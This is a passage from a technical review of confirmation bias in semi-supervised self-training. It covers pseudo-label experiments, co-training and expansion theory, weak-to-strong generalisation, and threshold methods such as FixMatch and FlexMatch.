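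The push towards certainty must therefore come from another part of the method. One source is sharpening, which raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them. Squaring 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives a target of about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02, which increases the probability of dog. A hard label is the extreme case, and *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) argues that it makes errors accumulate faster because it discards the model's uncertainty. Another source is an entropy term in the loss, which penalises uncertain outputs and so favours whichever class is already ahead. A confidence threshold affects when the push begins, because the fox image stays out of training until similar images have raised the model's confidence in its label above the threshold. Its own hard label then keeps the confidence there.

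Self-training also needs this push to help. Kumar and colleagues trained a network on upright digits, then had it label digits at gradually increasing angles, up to 60 degrees. With hard labels and regularisation, it reached 83.8 per cent accuracy on the most rotated digits, compared with 44.1 per cent with soft labels and 45.8 per cent with hard labels but no regularisation. An unregularised linear classifier can fit its own hard labels by multiplying all its weights by a large number, which raises its certainty without changing its predictions.

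Kumar and colleagues also bounded how fast errors can build up in linear classifiers with limited weights. If the data stay the same, a starting loss of α can grow to at most α(T + 1) after T rounds, so a loss of 0.02 could reach 0.12 after five. If the data shift a little in each round, the loss can grow exponentially. Both are worst-case results for a loss that also penalises correct predictions close to the decision boundary.

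### Measuring the loop

The most direct measurement of confirmation bias comes from Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. They held back 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and, in the hardest version, used true labels for only 500 of the rest. Their basic method, which they call naive pseudo-labelling, works as follows:

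1. Train a 13-layer network on the labelled images for ten epochs.
2. Give every unlabelled image the network's output as a soft pseudo-label.
3. Train on all the images for one epoch, storing the network's new predictions.
4. Replace the pseudo-labels with these predictions and return to step 3, for 400 epochs in total.

Soft labels don't push the network towards confident predictions, so the loss includes an entropy term that does. A second term discourages the network from putting every image in the same class.

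Arazo and colleagues then tested two changes. The first puts at least 16 images with true labels in every batch of 100. Without this minimum, a batch contains about one such image, and pseudo-labels outnumber true labels by 89 to 1. The minimum reduces that ratio to about 5 to 1.

The second change is mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels in random proportions. If a blend is 70 per cent a fox with the pseudo-label "dog" and 30 per cent a cat, the target is 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. Since few targets put all their probability on one class, the network can't reduce the loss simply by becoming certain. Researchers still use mixup to limit confirmation bias. *ADAPT* (2025), a method for detecting malware as it changes over time, includes it for this reason and also calls the bias "self-poisoning".

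The table shows validation error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 500 labels, the naive method did worse than a network trained on the labelled images alone, which had an error of 43.64 per cent. The comparison is inexact because the labelled-only network used stronger data augmentation and dropout, and its error was measured on the test set. With 4,000 labels, the naive method did considerably better than the labelled-only network, which had an error of 19.26 per cent.

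To check whether the network was growing more certain of its mistakes, Arazo and colleagues computed this quantity after each epoch:

r = −(1/M) Σ (1/C) Σ log h_c(x)

The outer sum covers the M images that the network currently gets wrong, the inner sum covers the C classes, and h_c(x) is the probability the network gives class c. With ten classes, r is 2.30 if every class gets the same probability and 4.15 if one class gets 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. In naive training, r rose sharply. Mixup reduced it, and with 500 labels, so did setting a minimum number of true labels.

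This measure has a weakness because the set of wrong predictions changes from epoch to epoch. If training corrects the low-confidence mistakes first, the average confidence of the rest rises even if none of them has changed. Certainty also doesn't account for all of the damage. With 500 labels, adding the minimum to mixup lowered r only slightly but cut the error from 32.10 to 13.68 per cent.

All four versions generate pseudo-labels in the same way, so the differences in error come from how training uses them. The naive method fails partly because wrong labels far outnumber true ones and partly because the network fits each wrong label too closely. Fixing only one of these problems still left about a third of the images misclassified. Some of mixup's benefit is unrelated to pseudo-labels, since it also lowered the error when training on labelled images alone, from 43.64 to 37.60 per cent.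 But that 6-point reduction is smaller than the 20-point reduction in naive pseudo-labelling. Adding more true labels to each batch helped only up to a point. With 64 per batch, the error rose to 19.40 per cent, probably because the network saw the same 500 images too often.

The two changes together were not enough for every network. A Wide ResNet with 1.5 million parameters reached an error of 6.40 per cent with 4,000 labels, but 29.50 per cent with 500. Arazo and colleagues attribute this to stronger confirmation bias, in which the network fits wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images. With 500 labels, switching off a random 10 per cent of units during training lowered the error to 14.14 per cent, and combining this lighter dropout with random colour changes gave 10.94 per cent. Switching off 30 per cent of units gave 30.56 per cent. Such large jumps suggest that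 small differences can lead training to either a good or a bad solution. Size alone does not explain the failure, because the 13-layer network, with 3 million parameters, did about as well as or better than a ResNet with 11 million.

### When an ensemble trains on its own agreement

An ensemble faces the same problem, and its members also become more alike. If the three models that share some of their mistakes, each with 80 per cent accuracy, all train on the majority's labels until they reproduce every one, they will agree on all of those examples, including the ones the majority got wrong.

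| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Images on which all three agree | 73.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the majority label | 86.9% | 86.9% |

Combining the models' labels improves each model by 7 points. But a third round would change nothing, because the majority labels are now the same as the labels the models trained on. The 13.1 per cent of images with wrong labels include the 10 per cent that all three models got wrong from the start. On most of the rest, about 3 per cent of all images, one model was originally right but the other two outvoted it. In the first round, that disagreement was a sign that the label might be wrong, but after the second round the models agree on every image.

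The models agree because they trained on the same labels, so the rise in agreement from 73 to 100 per cent is not new evidence that the labels are right. Real networks may not reproduce every label, and they can still disagree about new images, so the loss of diversity is usually more gradual.

In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) studied Co-teaching, a method in which two networks select training examples for each other. Some of the labels in their data were wrong, and each network passed on the examples whose labels it fitted best. In ten trials on handwritten digits, the networks' outputs gradually converged, and Yu and colleagues argue that the method then works like self-training with a single network. Networks that trained only on examples they disagreed about mostly did not converge, but training this way could not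 handle wrong labels by itself.

In *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019), two networks that labelled images for each other produced better pseudo-labels than self-training did, but they gradually converged to the same function and could no longer correct each other's mistakes. *Agreement or Disagreement in Noise-tolerant Mutual Learning?* (2022) reports similar convergence on digits and CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent wrong labels, although networks trained together were still more robust than networks trained separately. Exchanging labels seems to help most early on, while the networks still differ.

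*Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) shows that two classifiers can improve each other if they disagree enough at the start. It also shows that their disagreement and error rates then converge, which is why further rounds stop helping. The classifiers can make each other worse if there are too few labelled examples. If there are too many, they are already too good to improve each other much.

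*Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) is more optimistic. It trains each model towards the ensemble's average prediction, and argues that varying the starting weights and the order of training data prevents a complete loss of diversity. But the diversity it describes is partly in the weights, because the models "converge to different solutions in parameter space while still agreeing in function space". Such models may be accurate, but comparing them cannot reveal their mistakes when they make the same predictions.

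Training on consensus can also introduce new errors. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a vision-language model on its own majority answers to questions about charts. In all five runs, the accuracy of its majority answers fell, by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the kinds of chart in the training data and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on other kinds. Training must therefore have replaced some correct majority answers with wrong ones, whereas in the idealised example above the majority answer stays the same.

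They also measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones. On the kinds of chart used for training, this separation got worse in all five runs, as we would expect if training had produced agreement regardless of correctness. On the other kinds, it improved somewhat even though accuracy fell. Training on consensus therefore does not always make agreement less informative, at least on examples outside the training data.

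### Easy examples enter first

Pseudo-labels can also fail to help when nearly all of them are correct, because a confidence threshold fills the training set with examples the model can already classify.

Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, measured this on 10,000 sky photographs in seven classes. They trained a classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network, then accepted its pseudo-labels when its confidence was at least 0.95. The table shows four of the true classes for a classifier trained on 100 labels.

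| Sky type | Share of the unlabelled pool | Coverage | Share of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 21.5% | 71.5% | 44.5% |
| Storm and rain clouds | 30.0% | 32.4% | 28.1% |
| High, thin clouds | 11.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| Mixed clouds | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.4% |

Purity was 94.6 per cent overall, but only a third of the accepted "mixed" labels were correct. With 3,999 true labels, purity rose to 97.7 per cent, and coverage was still 94 per cent for clear sky and 23 per cent for mixed clouds.

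With 100 true labels, pseudo-labelling raised accuracy from 63.5 to 64.6 per cent, but a control that spent the same number of extra updates on the labelled images reached 65.0 per cent. Across six sizes of labelled set, the difference between pseudo-labelling and this control ranged from −0.65 to +0.12 points. Bou Dagher and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that the accepted images contained little new information, rather than that their labels were wrong. The experiment used only one round of pseudo-labelling and never adjusted the pretrained network, so other set-ups might gain more.

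Selecting examples by agreement can have the same effect, since models tend to agree on easy examples. This fits Abdolali and colleagues' result, in which the strictest rule gave the purest labels but a less accurate final network.

### Classes that start ahead gain more

A skew towards one class can grow from round to round because each doubtful example assigned to that class is lost to another. Suppose a pool contains 100 dogs and 100 foxes, and a model labels 95 of the dogs correctly but only 70 of the foxes. It assigns 125 "dog" labels and 75 "fox" labels. The next model trains on data in which dogs seem to make up 62.5 per cent of the pool, so it is likely to label even more doubtful foxes as dogs.

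Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, studied which classes and groups benefit from semi-supervised learning. They define a benefit ratio for each group:

benefit ratio = (a_semi − a_baseline) / (a_ideal − a_baseline)

The three accuracies come from a model trained with the unlabelled data (semi-supervised), a model trained on the labelled examples alone (the baseline), and a model trained with true labels for everything (the ideal). If the baseline is 60 per cent and the ideal is 90, a semi-supervised accuracy of 84 per cent gives a ratio of 0.8. An accuracy of 57 per cent gives −0.1, because the unlabelled data made the model less accurate.

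On both images and text, groups with higher baseline accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, accuracy on cars kept improving, while accuracy on dogs remained low. In another, five classes had 25 labels each and the other five had 12, and accuracy on dogs fell during training. The effect also appeared within classes. When Zhu and colleagues trained models on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 and tested them on its 100 narrower ones, some of the narrower categories had negative benefit ratios, which accuracy for each broad category would not reveal.

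Their theory compares the harm from wrong pseudo-labels with the benefit of having more examples. It approximates the benefit ratio as:

1 − η/Δ

Here η is the share of wrong labels in the group's combined training data, and Δ is how much the larger number of examples lowers an upper bound on the error. For a group with 100 labelled examples among 10,000, Δ is about 0.27 at 95 per cent confidence. A baseline error of 10 per cent gives a ratio of about 0.63, and an error of 30 per cent gives about −0.11. The ratio is only a rough guide because it compares upper bounds rather than actual errors.

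Zhu and colleagues also tested models that classified online comments mentioning people of different races as toxic or non-toxic. With 400 labels, the benefit ratio ranged from −0.14 for non-toxic comments mentioning Latino people to 0.29 for non-toxic comments mentioning white people. With 800 labels and balanced data, all eight ratios were positive. Individual ratios are unreliable. The ratio for non-toxic comments mentioning white people was 0.29, 0.04, −0.07 and 0.20 across the four settings. The results are clearer evidence that the benefit varies between groups than of where any one group ranks.

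### Early mistakes and scarce labels

Errors made early in training matter most, because later pseudo-labels build on them. When true labels are scarce, the model makes more early errors and has fewer correct examples to fix them.

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, tested this on artificial data in which two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained FlexMatch, a semi-supervised method with adjustable confidence thresholds, for 200 iterations. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 iterations, training corrected only a few more of the wrong pseudo-labels.

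They then added extra pseudo-labels, obtained by clustering nearby points, for five epochs at different stages of training. On average over 20 experiments, these labels helped most when added at the very start. This supports the idea that early errors become entrenched, but the later labels may also have helped less because they had less training time left to take effect, and because the extra labels were mostly better than the model's own only in the early stage.

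Selecting labels by agreement does not solve the problem of a weak initial model. *Improved Training for Self-Training by Confidence Assessments* (2017) used dropout to obtain many predictions from one network and accepted the labels on which they agreed. The method was sensitive to the initial training stage and did poorly with a very small labelled set.

Researchers who extract facts from text have long called a similar problem semantic drift. A program might start with a few city names, search for phrases that often appear near them, such as "mayor of", and use those phrases to find more cities. If it accepts "flights to" as a phrase for cities, it will also collect countries and islands. These names lead to new phrases, such as "the king of", which bring in more countries. After several rounds, the names may still fit the program's phrases but no longer form a list of cities. As with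 pseudo-labels, one early mistake becomes evidence for later ones. The Coupled Pattern Learner, introduced in 2009, limits this drift by learning many categories together and rejecting names that would belong to two incompatible categories.

### Telling confirmation bias apart from similar problems

Three other problems can look like confirmation bias because they can also make a model confidently wrong. Telling them apart requires some examples with known labels.

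Ordinary label noise comes from outside the model, for instance from careless annotators. Zhu and colleagues treat pseudo-labels as a kind of label noise in which the chance of error depends on the example, but wrong pseudo-labels are harder to detect by their loss early in training. Networks usually learn the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so an annotator's random mistakes tend to have a high loss at first, which Co-teaching uses to filter them out. A model's own wrong hard labels have a relatively low loss from the beginning because they match its predictions. Wrong labels with a high loss early in training are therefore more likely to be ordinary noise.

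Overconfidence can arise without feedback from pseudo-labels, as it did in Lee's network after training on labelled digits alone. A control like that of Bou Dagher and colleagues, with the same number of updates but only true labels, can separate overconfidence from the effect of pseudo-labels. If certainty on wrong predictions rises equally with and without pseudo-labels, they are not the cause. Overconfidence also leaves the predicted class unchanged, so rescaling the probabilities can fix it, but rescaling cannot correct a wrong pseudo-label.

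**A bad seed set** is a labelled set that misrepresents the data, such as one in which every fox is red. It causes errors before any training on pseudo-labels, and confirmation bias makes those errors persist or spread. To detect confirmation bias, we can add the missing true labels, in this case for Arctic foxes, partway through training and compare two models. One continues from its current weights and pseudo-labels, while the other starts again from the improved labelled set. If both soon classify Arctic foxes correctly, the seed set was the main problem. If only the restarted model does, the earlier pseudo-labels are preventing the other from correcting its errors.

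## When does training on imperfect labels correct errors instead?

Self-training often improves accuracy even though some of its pseudo-labels are wrong. This can happen when most wrong labels lie among correct ones, and when the student has to label similar examples alike instead of memorising each label. Training usually doesn't correct a mistake that covers a whole group of similar examples.

### Correction by neighbours

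Each letter in the graph below stands for a photograph of a fox, and the photograph's pseudo-label follows the letter. Lines join photographs that look alike. E, F and G show Arctic foxes, and C shows an ordinary fox but has a wrong label.

```
 A fox ----- B fox                   F dog
   |       /   |                   /   |
   |     /     |                 /     |
   |   /       |               /       |
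 C dog ----- D fox ----- E dog ----- G dog
```

Suppose the student's loss is the number of pseudo-labels it contradicts plus the number of lines whose two ends it labels differently.

| Student's labels | Pseudo-labels contradicted | Lines with different ends | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the pseudo-labels | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C changed to "fox" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Dog" for all seven | 3 | 0 | 3 |
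| "Fox" for all seven | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Changing C to "fox" gives the lowest loss, because it contradicts one label but removes the conflict on three lines. The student corrects this mistake without a true label for C. It still labels the Arctic foxes as dogs, because correcting them would contradict three more labels and remove the conflict on only one line, the one between D and E.

The result also depends on how much a conflict on a line counts relative to a contradicted label. If it counts less than a third as much, the student gets the lowest loss by repeating every pseudo-label, including the one on C. If it counts more than twice as much, the student gets the lowest loss by predicting "dog" for all seven, because four of the pseudo-labels are "dog".

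In a neural network, consistency regularisation plays the role of the lines. In *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, Wang and Zhou (2010) draw one such graph for each view and let labels spread along the lines of both. They prove that every unlabelled example gets the right label if and only if two conditions hold. A chain of lines from either graph must connect each example to a labelled one, and the correct labels that reach an example must outweigh the wrong ones. Unlabelled data can show whether the first condition holds, but checking the second requires true labels.

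### Random and systematic errors

Random mistakes are the easiest to correct in this way. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila gave random labels to some of the SVHN house-number images. With half the labels random, temporal ensembling lost almost no accuracy, and with 80 per cent random it still classified over 90 per cent of images correctly. Ordinary supervised training lost accuracy even when a small share of the labels was random.

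Laine and Aila propose that the consistency term merges similar images into clusters, and each cluster then takes the correct label because that label is the most common in it. When 80 per cent of the labels are random, a tenth of those are still right by chance, so 20 + 8 = 28 per cent of the images of any digit have the correct label. Each wrong label appears on 8 per cent, so the correct label is 3.5 times as common as any other. The method also needed a strong consistency term, whose weight was ten times as high in the tests with at least half the labels random as in those with 20 per cent or fewer.

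This tolerance does not extend to the model's own labelling errors. These errors depend on image features, so similar images tend to get the same wrong label, and the network can learn that pattern as easily as a correct one. If a model labels all 100 Arctic foxes in a pool of 10,000 photographs as dogs, these errors make up only 1 per cent of the pseudo-labels. But none of the Arctic foxes has a correct label, and smoothing makes the wrong label more uniform.

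### The expansion condition in co-training

Correct labels can spread only if the groups of examples within a class connect to one another. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) turns this into a condition that is much weaker than independence between the two views. Each classifier is either confident that an example is positive or has no opinion. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, for any two sets of examples on which the classifiers might be confident:

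Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)]

Suppose both classifiers are confident about 20 per cent of the positive pages, exactly one is confident about 10 per cent, and neither is confident about the remaining 70 per cent. The condition then holds for any ε up to 0.5. The confident classifier can label the 10 per cent for the other. Without these pages, the process would stop with most pages still unlabelled.

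Balcan and colleagues prove that expansion is enough for repeated rounds of co-training to reach any target error rate ε. The number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the views were independent, a single round could be enough.

However, the proof assumes that the classifiers are never confident and wrong. Balcan and colleagues relax this assumption by letting a small share η of the spreading go to examples of the opposite class. The table applies their formulas with ε = 1 and η = 0.01 to equal numbers of positive and negative examples, starting from 5 per cent of the positives.

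| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives labelled positive | 10% | 34% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Negatives labelled positive | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11% | 21% | 60% |
| Purity | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 90% | 83% | 62% |

Purity falls slowly while many positives remain to be found. Once nearly all of them have labels, only negatives are left to add, and purity drops quickly. Balcan and colleagues saw qualitatively similar behaviour in simulations. A rule that stops only when the pool is empty can therefore continue well past the best round.

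### A guarantee for deep networks

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, applied the idea of expansion to a student that trains on a teacher's pseudo-labels. Two examples are neighbours if slightly altered versions of them can coincide. The analysis makes three assumptions:

- In every class, fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong.
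- Within a class, any set of examples no larger than the worst class's share of wrong labels has a neighbourhood more than three times its size.
- Less than a share μ of examples have an altered version that belongs to another class.

The student minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency across altered versions. Its error then satisfies:

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

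Here c is either the factor by which neighbourhoods expand or one divided by the error rate in the worst class, whichever is smaller. If 16 per cent of the pseudo-labels are wrong in each class and c is 6, the student's error is at most 6.4 per cent plus 2.4μ.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose 160 of 1,000 foxes have the pseudo-label "dog", and the student repeats this mistake on 100 of them.

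1. The neighbourhood of these 100 foxes contains at least 600 foxes, and a fully consistent student has to label all of them "dog".
2. At most 160 of the 600 have wrong pseudo-labels, so the student contradicts at least 440 correct ones.
3. Labelling every fox correctly would contradict only the 160 wrong labels, so it gives a lower loss.

The argument fails for groups of 32 foxes or fewer. Their neighbourhood may contain only 192 foxes, including all 160 with wrong labels, which leaves only 32 correct labels for the student to contradict. The student may therefore keep 32 old mistakes and, by a similar argument, make 32 new ones. These 64 mistakes are the 6.4 per cent in the bound.

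The guarantee weakens quickly as the pseudo-labels get worse. If every class has the same error rate, μ is zero and neighbourhoods are as large as the theorem can use, initial errors of 10, 20 and 30 per cent give bounds of 2.2, 10 and 25.7 per cent. At an initial error of one third, the bound is no lower than the initial error. This limit comes from the proof, and self-training may still work above it, since temporal ensembling coped with a much higher rate of random label errors. The limit applies to each class separately, so the guarantee does not hold if 40 per cent of the foxes have wrong labels, even when the average error is low.

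Expansion is also hard to verify, because it concerns all possible images, not just the training set. Wei and colleagues searched the images that a generator could produce and found correctly classified images close to misclassified ones. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. These examples make the assumption plausible for photographs, but they do not establish that c exceeds 3.

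Other guarantees also require a reasonably accurate starting point. Amini and colleagues describe one in which self-training approaches the lowest achievable error if the error of the first pseudo-labels is below a fixed constant.

### Students that outperform weak teachers

Since 2023, much of the theory has concerned weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a large pretrained student learns from a weaker teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) cites an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which a GPT-4-level language model, trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two.

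*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) used an even simpler teacher. It labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier using sentence features from a pretrained network. The student's figures are the worst of five runs.

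| True class | Teacher's error | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on reviews the teacher did not label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made slightly more than the teacher on positive ones. Lang and colleagues treated paraphrases as neighbours and measured how well the correctly labelled reviews connected to the wrongly labelled ones. The expansion score was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, which fits the theory. But the positive class also started with three times as many errors, which could also explain the difference.

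Correction also depends on the choice of student. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", which would reproduce the teacher's rule exactly and correct none of its errors. Lang and colleagues also relax one of the strictest requirements in the result by Wei and colleagues. They only require the student to give most examples the same label as most of those examples' neighbours, instead of being consistent under every possible alteration.

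Later work relates the student's gain to its failure to copy the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected difference between the student's and the teacher's error depends on how far their predictions differ. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so when the teacher's error falls tenfold, the student's falls about a hundredfold. In other cases there is no improvement, depending on the target and on when training stops.

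### A large success: Noisy Student

*Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) remains a prominent example of self-training at scale. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The method works as follows:

1. Train a teacher on the labelled ImageNet photographs.
2. Use it to label 300 million other images, and filter these down to 81 million distinct ones.
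3. Train a student of equal or larger size on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together, adding noise through dropout, random omission of layers and strong image alterations.
4. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2, for three rounds in total.

Accuracy rose from 85.0 to 88.4 per cent. The larger network accounted for 0.5 points of the gain and the training method for 2.9. The final figure was 2.0 points above the previous best, which came from a model that needed 3.5 billion weakly labelled Instagram images. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of especially difficult photographs, rose from 61.0 to 83.7 per cent.

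The design matches the theory in that the teacher was already accurate and the student had to reproduce the teacher's labels from altered images, which makes individual mistakes harder to copy.

*End-to-end Jordanian dialect speech-to-text self-supervised learning framework* (2026) applied the same method to much less data, with 12.5 hours of labelled speech and five unlabelled batches of 2.5 hours each. It reports that the word error rate fell with each generation of the model. The method is thus still in use for languages with few transcripts, but this experiment is too small to test whether the gains at ImageNet's scale carry over to speech.

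### When two classifiers can improve each other

With two classifiers, each can also get correct labels from the other. Suppose that, on 1,000 examples with two classes, classifier A makes 100 mistakes, classifier B makes 120, and they disagree on 196 examples. A is wrong on at most 100 of those 196, so it is right on at least 96, all of which B gets wrong. If they disagreed on only 20, B would be wrong on all 20, and its labels could not correct any of A's mistakes.

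Wang and Zhou build their 2017 analysis on this reasoning. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂, it can guarantee that both classifiers improve in the first round only if their initial disagreement exceeds:

max(ε₁ + ε₂/2, ε₂ + ε₁/2)

In the example, the disagreement is 19.6 per cent, above the threshold of 17 per cent. For two classifiers that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, the threshold is 30 per cent. Independent classifiers would narrowly exceed it, disagreeing 32 per cent of the time, but the models with shared mistakes from the earlier calculation disagree only 17.8 per cent of the time.

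Accuracy stops improving once pseudo-labels greatly outnumber true labels, because one classifier then becomes nearly a copy of the other and has nearly the same error rate.

The threshold is too strict as a practical test. In *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2007), two classifiers for course home pages started with 12 labelled pages and error rates of 15.1 and 17.9 per cent. Their disagreement was 15.7 per cent, well below the threshold of 25.5 per cent, yet after 60 rounds their errors had fallen to 11.9 and 12.7 per cent. Classifiers that fail the test may therefore still improve, although this proof doesn't guarantee it.

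In their 2017 analysis, Wang and Zhou assume that each classifier picks examples for the other at random, which they treat as the worst case. Selecting confident examples may reduce the number of wrong labels, but they point out that it is not guaranteed to do better than random selection. A guarantee would need strong assumptions about how confidence relates to correctness.

### Cases where accuracy fell

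The 2007 experiments also include small losses in accuracy. On a chess endgame data set with 130 labelled examples, Wang and Zhou paired a support vector machine with a naive Bayes classifier. The error of the weaker naive Bayes classifier fell from 18.2 to 12.8 per cent, but that of the support vector machine rose from 8.7 to 9.0 per cent, probably because the labels it received were less accurate than its own predictions. On tic-tac-toe positions with 40 labelled examples, the error of both classifiers rose, from 35.5 to 35.9 per cent and from 39.2 to 39.6 per cent. Differences this small could be chance, even when averaged over 20 runs. Arazo and colleagues found much larger losses with 500 labels.

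Theoretical work identifies clearer cases in which more pseudo-labels or more training do harm. Zeinalpour and Najafi studied a student that has the same linear form as its teacher and trains only on the teacher's predictions for m new examples. If m is too small, the student learns too little of the true pattern. Once m is at least the number of parameters, the student can recover the teacher exactly, including the effects of noise in the teacher's training data. The student outperforms the teacher only for values of m in between, and that range depends on the noise and on how the inputs vary. They also cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which the student's advantage disappeared as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

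Training time has a similar effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a small nonlinear student network that learns from a linear teacher. When data were plentiful, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but training for too long could worsen its performance. When data were scarce, the student fitted the wrong labels, and whether this did harm depended on the number of examples.

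Both analyses describe simplified models, so their exact thresholds do not transfer to large networks.

### Conditions that separate the two outcomes

| | Training tends to correct errors | Training tends to preserve or add errors |
|---|---|---|
| Position of wrong labels | Scattered among correct labels on similar examples | Concentrated in a group of similar examples |
| Initial accuracy | Correct labels clearly outnumber wrong ones in every class | One class or subgroup has mostly wrong labels, even if the average is good |
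| Structure of the data | Examples of one class connect to each other and rarely to other classes | Parts of a class are isolated, or classes overlap |
| Student | Noise, smoothness or better features prevent it from copying each label | It can memorise the labels or reproduce the teacher's rule |
| Second classifier | Similar accuracy, with many different mistakes | Much weaker, or wrong on the same examples |
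| Amount of training | Stops while new labels still add correct information | Continues until the student matches its teacher or mostly wrong labels remain to be added |

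## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how can it be checked?

Safeguards against confirmation bias interrupt the loop between labelling and training at different points. Selection rules keep wrong labels out of training, independent models supply labels that do not repeat the student's mistakes, and changes to the student's training limit the damage from errors that get through. Checking whether a safeguard has worked requires comparing the pseudo-labels with true labels that the models have not trained on.

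### FixMatch and its fixed threshold

FixMatch, introduced in 2020, is the method that researchers most often extend or use as a baseline. It handles each unlabelled image as follows:

1. Alter the image slightly, for instance by flipping or shifting it, and predict its class.
2. Accept the top class as a hard pseudo-label if its probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.95. Otherwise, ignore the image in this update.
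3. Alter the same image heavily, and train the network to predict the accepted label from that version.

The heavily altered version of an image is harder to classify, so the network can learn something even from a label it made itself. In *CLS*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) measured 94.85 per cent accuracy for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, compared with 60.78 per cent for training on the labelled images alone with the same kind of heavy alterations.

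A single threshold for all classes accepts more images from classes that are already easy for the network. In *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022), Chen, Jiang and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class. Accuracy rose from 60 to 80 per cent in some classes and fell from 15 per cent to zero in others.

*Don't fear the unlabelled* (2022) shows the same problem with 10,000 labels. One version of FixMatch in its comparison heavily alters the labelled images as well as the unlabelled ones. A corrected version then subtracts the pseudo-label loss on the labelled images to offset the bias of the unlabelled loss.

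| Training on CIFAR-100 | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 62.62% | 28% |
| Original FixMatch | 71.93% | 29% |
| FixMatch with altered labelled images | 69.28% | 23% |
| The same, with the correction | 71.22% | 31% |

FixMatch added 7 to 9 points overall but little or nothing for the worst class. The figures for that class are rough because they come from one run and each class has only 100 test images, so the difference between 28 and 29 per cent is one image.

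### Thresholds that adapt to each class

*FlexMatch* (2021) gives each class its own threshold and adjusts it during training, so that difficult classes also contribute pseudo-labels. A simple rule of this kind scales each class's threshold by its number of confident predictions relative to the class with the most. If the model predicts "car" with at least 0.95 confidence for 1,000 images but "dog" for only 600, the threshold for dogs becomes 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57.

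*Debiasing, calibrating, and improving Semi-supervised Learning performance via simple Ensemble Projector* (Nguyen, 2023) compared the two methods in the same code base. The table shows error rates averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 400 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 12.66% | 4.26% | 45.38% | 2.02% |
| FlexMatch | 5.29% | 4.24% | 40.73% | 7.90% |

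Adaptive thresholds helped a great deal when labels were scarce and made no difference with 4,000 labels. On the house numbers in SVHN, they nearly quadrupled the error, possibly because some digits are less common than others in house numbers. A rule that lowers the threshold for classes with few confident predictions, on the assumption that they are hard to learn, would also lower it for a digit that is merely rare and let in wrong labels for that digit.

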